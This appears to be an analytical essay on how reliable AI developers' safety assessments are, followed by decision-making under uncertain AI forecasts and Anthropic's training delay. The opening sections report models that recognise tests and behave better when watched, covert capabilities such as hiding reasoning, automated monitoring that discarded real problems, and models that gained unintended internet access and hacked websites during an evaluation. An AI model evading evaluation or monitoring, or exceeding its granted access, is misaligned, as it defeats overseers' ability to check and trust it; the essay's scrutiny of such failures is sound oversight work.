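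Nobody knows what share of dangerous models pass safety assessments. To measure it directly, researchers would need a collection of frontier models that they knew, from evidence other than the assessment itself, to be dangerous. No such collection exists, and any dangerous model that passed would count as safe until it caused harm.

The best substitute is to train flawed models on purpose and see whether the assessment catches them, which Anthropic has done. If it caught 20 out of 20 such models, it could still pass up to 14% of models of that kind, at the usual 95% confidence level. A pass would still usefully reduce the danger in the example from 10% to 1.6% or less. But accidental flaws may be harder to find than those researchers put there. In August, Anthropic's experience with deliberately flawed training led it to conclude only that severe and widespread hidden misalignment was "somewhat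 unlikely".

Dangerous models could pass safety assessments more often for two reasons. First, some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its August assessment, saying it may be more common than the company believes. Second, investigators have to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI systems because there are too many transcripts for people to read. Mowshowitz reports that in two tests of Anthropic's monitoring, the second stage of filtering discarded most of the real problems.

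### How well the developers' replies hold up

A developer can reply that it never relies on a single test, and that several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. This is correct if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and has to pass four tests, each of which passes 95% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones. If the results are independent, passing all four reduces the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.8%.

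Suppose that one dangerous model in five can recognise tests and passes all of them. The other dangerous models pass each test 37.5% of the time, so half of all dangerous models still pass any single test. Passing all four tests reduces the probability that a model is dangerous only to about 2.9%, and more tests of the same kind would barely lower it further.

Anthropic's argument about misalignment in the August report has this kind of shared weakness. The first of its eight claims is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as hiding their reasoning or actions. Part of the evidence for this claim comes from reading chains of thought, which is becoming less reliable. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The problem in the February report was instead that some of the evidence counted against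 the conclusion. A score above the limit for ruling a model out should have slightly weakened the case for a low rating.

METR's agreement in May is a better example of how separate pieces of evidence can strengthen a conclusion, because a flaw in the survey could not have affected METR's own tests or the public's experience with Opus 4.6.

Developers can also say that the system worked, because outside review found the mistakes. METR did find a miscounted answer and a badly designed question, and Anthropic published a report that it knew outsiders would criticise. But what reviewers can find depends on what they see, and this has varied a great deal:

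| METR review | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research (May) | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Company scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, a staff interview and a few tests by METR | Could review and edit the summary |
| August report, misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
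| August report, automated research (November) | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact; METR could disclose this |

For the September assessment, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who have only the company's report can find bad reasoning in it, but not facts that the company left out or never noticed.

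Anthropic's right to veto METR's review was less worrying in the spring than it might seem, because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was conducting the review. People would have noticed if the result had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto. In November, Anthropic redacted key evidence, though METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk.

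Outside reviews also miss problems in the parts of a report they don't cover. METR did not examine the parts of the February report on chemical and biological weapons, in which Anthropic listed automatic filters as one of its main safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time. The February assessment therefore relied on a safeguard with a large gap. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and, according to Mowshowitz, changed its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It deserves credit for publishing this, but the correction came six months after the report, and the outside review played no part in it.

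Another reply is that releasing a model produces better evidence than any test, an argument that was important in METR's May verdict. If a widely available model could automate a whole field of research, some of its users would probably have noticed within months and said so. The lack of such reports is therefore evidence against that capability.

The absence of reported problems is much weaker evidence against rare or hidden failures. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous flaw, and such a flaw has only a 5% chance of being discovered in the first few months of use. If no flaw is discovered in that time, the chance that the model has one falls only to about 9.5%. Developers can also overlook serious failures in their own systems. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in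 three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Data from deployment also arrives after the decision to deploy, and for some models the public never gets any. Anthropic planned to use Model 2 only inside the company. It sensibly tried the model first in a few places with better controls, but the review before this internal use was much shorter than the one before a public release. Outsiders can learn from the staff's experience with such a model only if the company shows them the records, as Anthropic did for METR in the autumn.

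## Choosing what to do when forecasts are unreliable

Companies have to decide whether to release a model, and governments have to decide how much to spend on preparing for AI, even if nobody can tell them how fast AI will improve. Sometimes the best choice depends on whose forecast is right, but when it doesn't, people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do.

### A choice that survives disagreement

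Suppose AI progress will either stall or accelerate, and a government can prepare now or wait. Preparing might mean hiring people who can test frontier models and protecting the models from theft. The costs here are invented:

| Policy | Cost if progress stalls | Cost if it accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 70 |

A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the best policy for the same future. Preparing costs 10 more than waiting if progress stalls, but waiting costs 70 more than preparing if progress accelerates. A government that wants to keep its largest possible regret small should therefore prepare.

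It can also compare expected costs, which weight each outcome by its probability. If the chance of acceleration is *p*, the expected costs are

preparing: 10(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 10 + 20*p*

waiting: 100*p*

Preparing has a lower expected cost than waiting whenever *p* is above 1/8. An expert who puts the chance at 20% expects preparing to cost 14 and waiting to cost 20. One who puts it at 80% expects costs of 26 and 80. Both should recommend preparing, so the government doesn't need to find out which of them is right.

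The break-even probability comes from the two regrets:

regret of preparing / (regret of preparing + regret of waiting) = 10 / (10 + 70) = 1/8

Different costs can reverse the result. If preparing cost 60 when progress stalled and 80 when it accelerated, the largest regret would be 60 for preparing and 20 for waiting, so waiting would be better by that measure. The break-even probability of acceleration would be 75%. To minimize expected cost, the first expert should wait and the second should prepare, so their disagreement would affect the decision.

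Preparation that takes few resources but doesn't work has a similar effect. If the loss with preparation were 10 when progress stalled and 95 when it accelerated, the break-even probability of acceleration would be 67%. Some of the effort spent arguing about when AI progress will accelerate might be better used to find out whether the proposed precautions work.

### Whether to state a probability at all

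Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, argue that nobody can avoid using them. If the government accepts the costs in the table and waits, it is acting as if the chance of acceleration were below 1/8. It might as well state a number that others can challenge. Even the regret rule uses probabilities implicitly, since with two policies and two futures it always picks the policy that would have the lower expected cost if the futures were equally likely.

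A sceptic can reply that the choice shows only whether the government puts the probability above or below 1/8. It doesn't show that the government has, or should have, a more precise belief.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the stronger objection that forecasters of human extinction from AI can justify their probabilities to a sceptic only by personal judgement. The paper argues that they have neither similar past cases nor a reliable theory to work from. Astronomers, by contrast, have data on thousands of small asteroid impacts and enough physics to estimate how often large ones occur. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, yet the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

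Track records can't show whom to believe about such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that if the two answered different questions, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to have the better Brier score. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone's record contains.

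Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions. But they argue that governments owe people a justification for burdensome rules, such as limits on releasing models openly, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one.

A product manager at Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on forecasts too. Their view that restricting AI development would increase the risk is a claim about probabilities. Numbers are also clearer than words such as "negligible", which people interpret in very different ways.

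One of the reply's own examples shows another advantage of numbers, though by accident. It describes someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. After such an attack, this person raises the risk to one in a thousand. But those starting figures allow a rise to at most one in 10,000:

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had gone from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

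The reply is right that people should state their probabilities, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate enough to justify a law. Its main example of a successful forecast is Metaculus's on a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which reached 70% about two weeks beforehand. Forecasters had many earlier wars and troop movements to learn from, but no comparable record exists for human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker against short-range forecasts of AI abilities, which people can check against results.

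In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended resilience, which includes measures that limit harm whatever its source, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks. Many of these measures would be worth having even if AI progress stalled. But a government with a limited budget still has to choose between them, and to do that it needs at least a rough idea of what is likely to go wrong. Resilience also helps most with failures that people can recover from, so it would help less with a sudden and permanent loss of control.

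### Ranges of probabilities

A compromise is to give a range of probabilities. Two forecasters might both say that the next toss of a coin has a 50% chance of heads, even if one has seen it land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses and the other knows nothing about it. A range lets the second forecaster show that they know much less.

Bayesians reply that a single probability can represent this difference by how much it changes with new evidence. Suppose both forecasters initially considered every possible bias of the coin equally likely. If the next toss is heads, the first forecaster's estimate barely changes, while the second's rises to 67%.

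A range is most useful when every value in it supports the same choice. If the government in the example accepts only that the chance of acceleration is between 20% and 80%, it should prepare. If the range is 5% to 60%, the expected cost is 11 to 22 for preparing and 5 to 60 for waiting, so the government needs another rule. A common one, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, is to choose the policy with the lowest worst-case expected cost, in this case preparing.

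This rule can be far too cautious. Given a range of 0% to 100%, someone following it would prepare even if that meant a loss of 99 in both futures, just to avoid a possible loss of 100. The ends of a range also need justification, and experts can disagree about them as easily as about a single number.

### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who defined deep uncertainty, developed a method that doesn't start from an agreed forecast. In robust decision making, analysts look for policies that do reasonably well in many different futures:

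1. They list the possible policies and agree on what would count as failure.
2. They run each policy through a computer model of many futures, often thousands, with different assumptions in each. For AI, they might vary how fast time horizons double, whether gains in research speed compound and how long safeguards take to build. They don't have to say how likely each future is.
3. They look for the conditions in which each policy fails. Waiting might fail whenever dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards do.
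4. They revise or combine the policies to deal with those failures, then test the new versions.
5. They choose signposts, which are measurable events that show which kind of future is arriving, and decide in advance how to respond to each.

Once people know which futures would make a policy fail, they can work out how likely those futures would have to be to justify a different policy, as with the 1/8 in the example.

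RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in southern California. They found that its plan would do badly mainly if the region became drier, imported supplies fell more than expected and less rain soaked into the ground. Planners could prepare for that combination without agreeing on how likely it was. The planners also had a reasonable model of how water moves through the region. No comparably trusted model of AI progress exists, and simulating thousands of futures doesn't help if the model behind them all has the wrong structure.

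Signposts make a third policy possible in the invented example. The government could spend 4 on monitoring and start preparing only if it saw signs of acceleration. If progress did accelerate, the late start would raise the total cost to, say, 38. The policy's regret would then be 8 if progress accelerated and 4 if it did not, so its largest regret would be lower than the 10 from preparing immediately.

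If the monitoring missed the acceleration, however, the cost would be 104. With one miss in four, the policy's average cost under acceleration would be

0.75 × 38 + 0.25 × 104 = 54.5

which is almost 25 more than preparing at the start. Watching and waiting therefore requires signposts that are fast and reliable. Those for AI are often neither. METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models came almost four months after the date it applied to and depended on data that the company controls.

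### Planning for several futures

Governments face a similar choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. Their summary describes three scenarios for 2030, ranging from a slowdown to dramatic acceleration, but gives no probabilities for them. Such scenarios are enough to start testing policies, but choosing between two policies that each do better in a different scenario also requires some idea of how likely each scenario is.

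In their April 2026 RAND review of forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to plan for. Military planners similarly prepare for attacks without first agreeing on how likely they are. They favour investments that would be useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test models. They also say that security measures should respond to what a model can do, even before its release, while help for workers can begin as job losses appear. But governments would have to build the systems to provide that help beforehand.

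The review gives two examples of signposts that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By November 2026, models could manage about a week's work and Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research. AI had not clearly reached either signpost, but both measures were rising quickly. Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest timelines, much of the preparation they recommend would come too late.

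Language models wrote most of the review's first draft. The human authors report having to correct citations to nonexistent papers and claims that overstated their sources' confidence. They could correct these errors by checking the sources, but they can't check a claim about 2035 that way.

AI company staff have also asked for preparation that doesn't depend on an agreed forecast. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement says it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress. It asks for the means to slow down, so people could support it even if they thought slowing down now would be a mistake.

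### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones (Amodei, 2026). By September 2026, he thought AI was advancing drastically faster and that current models provided plenty of evidence about what can go wrong. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research.

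In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

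Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei suggests the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results:

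| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

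The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever staff and their AI systems have discovered in the meantime. The waiting periods have a similar weakness, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

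Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimates are not independent confirmation. METR's November measurement had already surprised the people who built the model, which is a good reason to doubt the model's exact figures. Lifland himself thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100 for the pretraining delay to gain a year.

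The delay could still be worthwhile, because its value depends mostly on what staff achieve in the six weeks. A company can't undo the theft of a model's weights, so if staff make the weights much harder to steal before the new model exists, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee might expose it.

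### The same uncertainty, opposite conclusions

Uncertainty can seem to justify almost any policy. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, but that Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h. Lifland also wants a pause as soon as possible, and would then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

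Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The fog comparison leaves out this risk, since a driver who stops isn't endangered by other cars' crashes. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the argument with an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds the technology and 60% if a competitor does. On those figures, Anthropic would be wrong to stop alone. But several companies could each reason this way, even though at most one of them can be the safest.

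People on each side could make their arguments easier to test by stating what would be lost under each policy in each possible future, and what probability would change their minds. They should also apply the same standard of evidence to both kinds of loss. Sarma and colleagues point out that failures to prepare are vivid, while nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented. Both losses are therefore easy to exaggerate, by imagining either a worse catastrophe or better inventions.

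Setting triggers for action in advance would also help, especially if someone with no stake in the result measured whether they had been met. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Neither condition can constrain anyone until its author specifies what evidence would meet it.

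Finally, anyone who proposes a delay could predict what it will achieve. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker who is told an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Anthropic could ask outside evaluators to record its security and alignment targets for the six weeks and report in January how many it had met.
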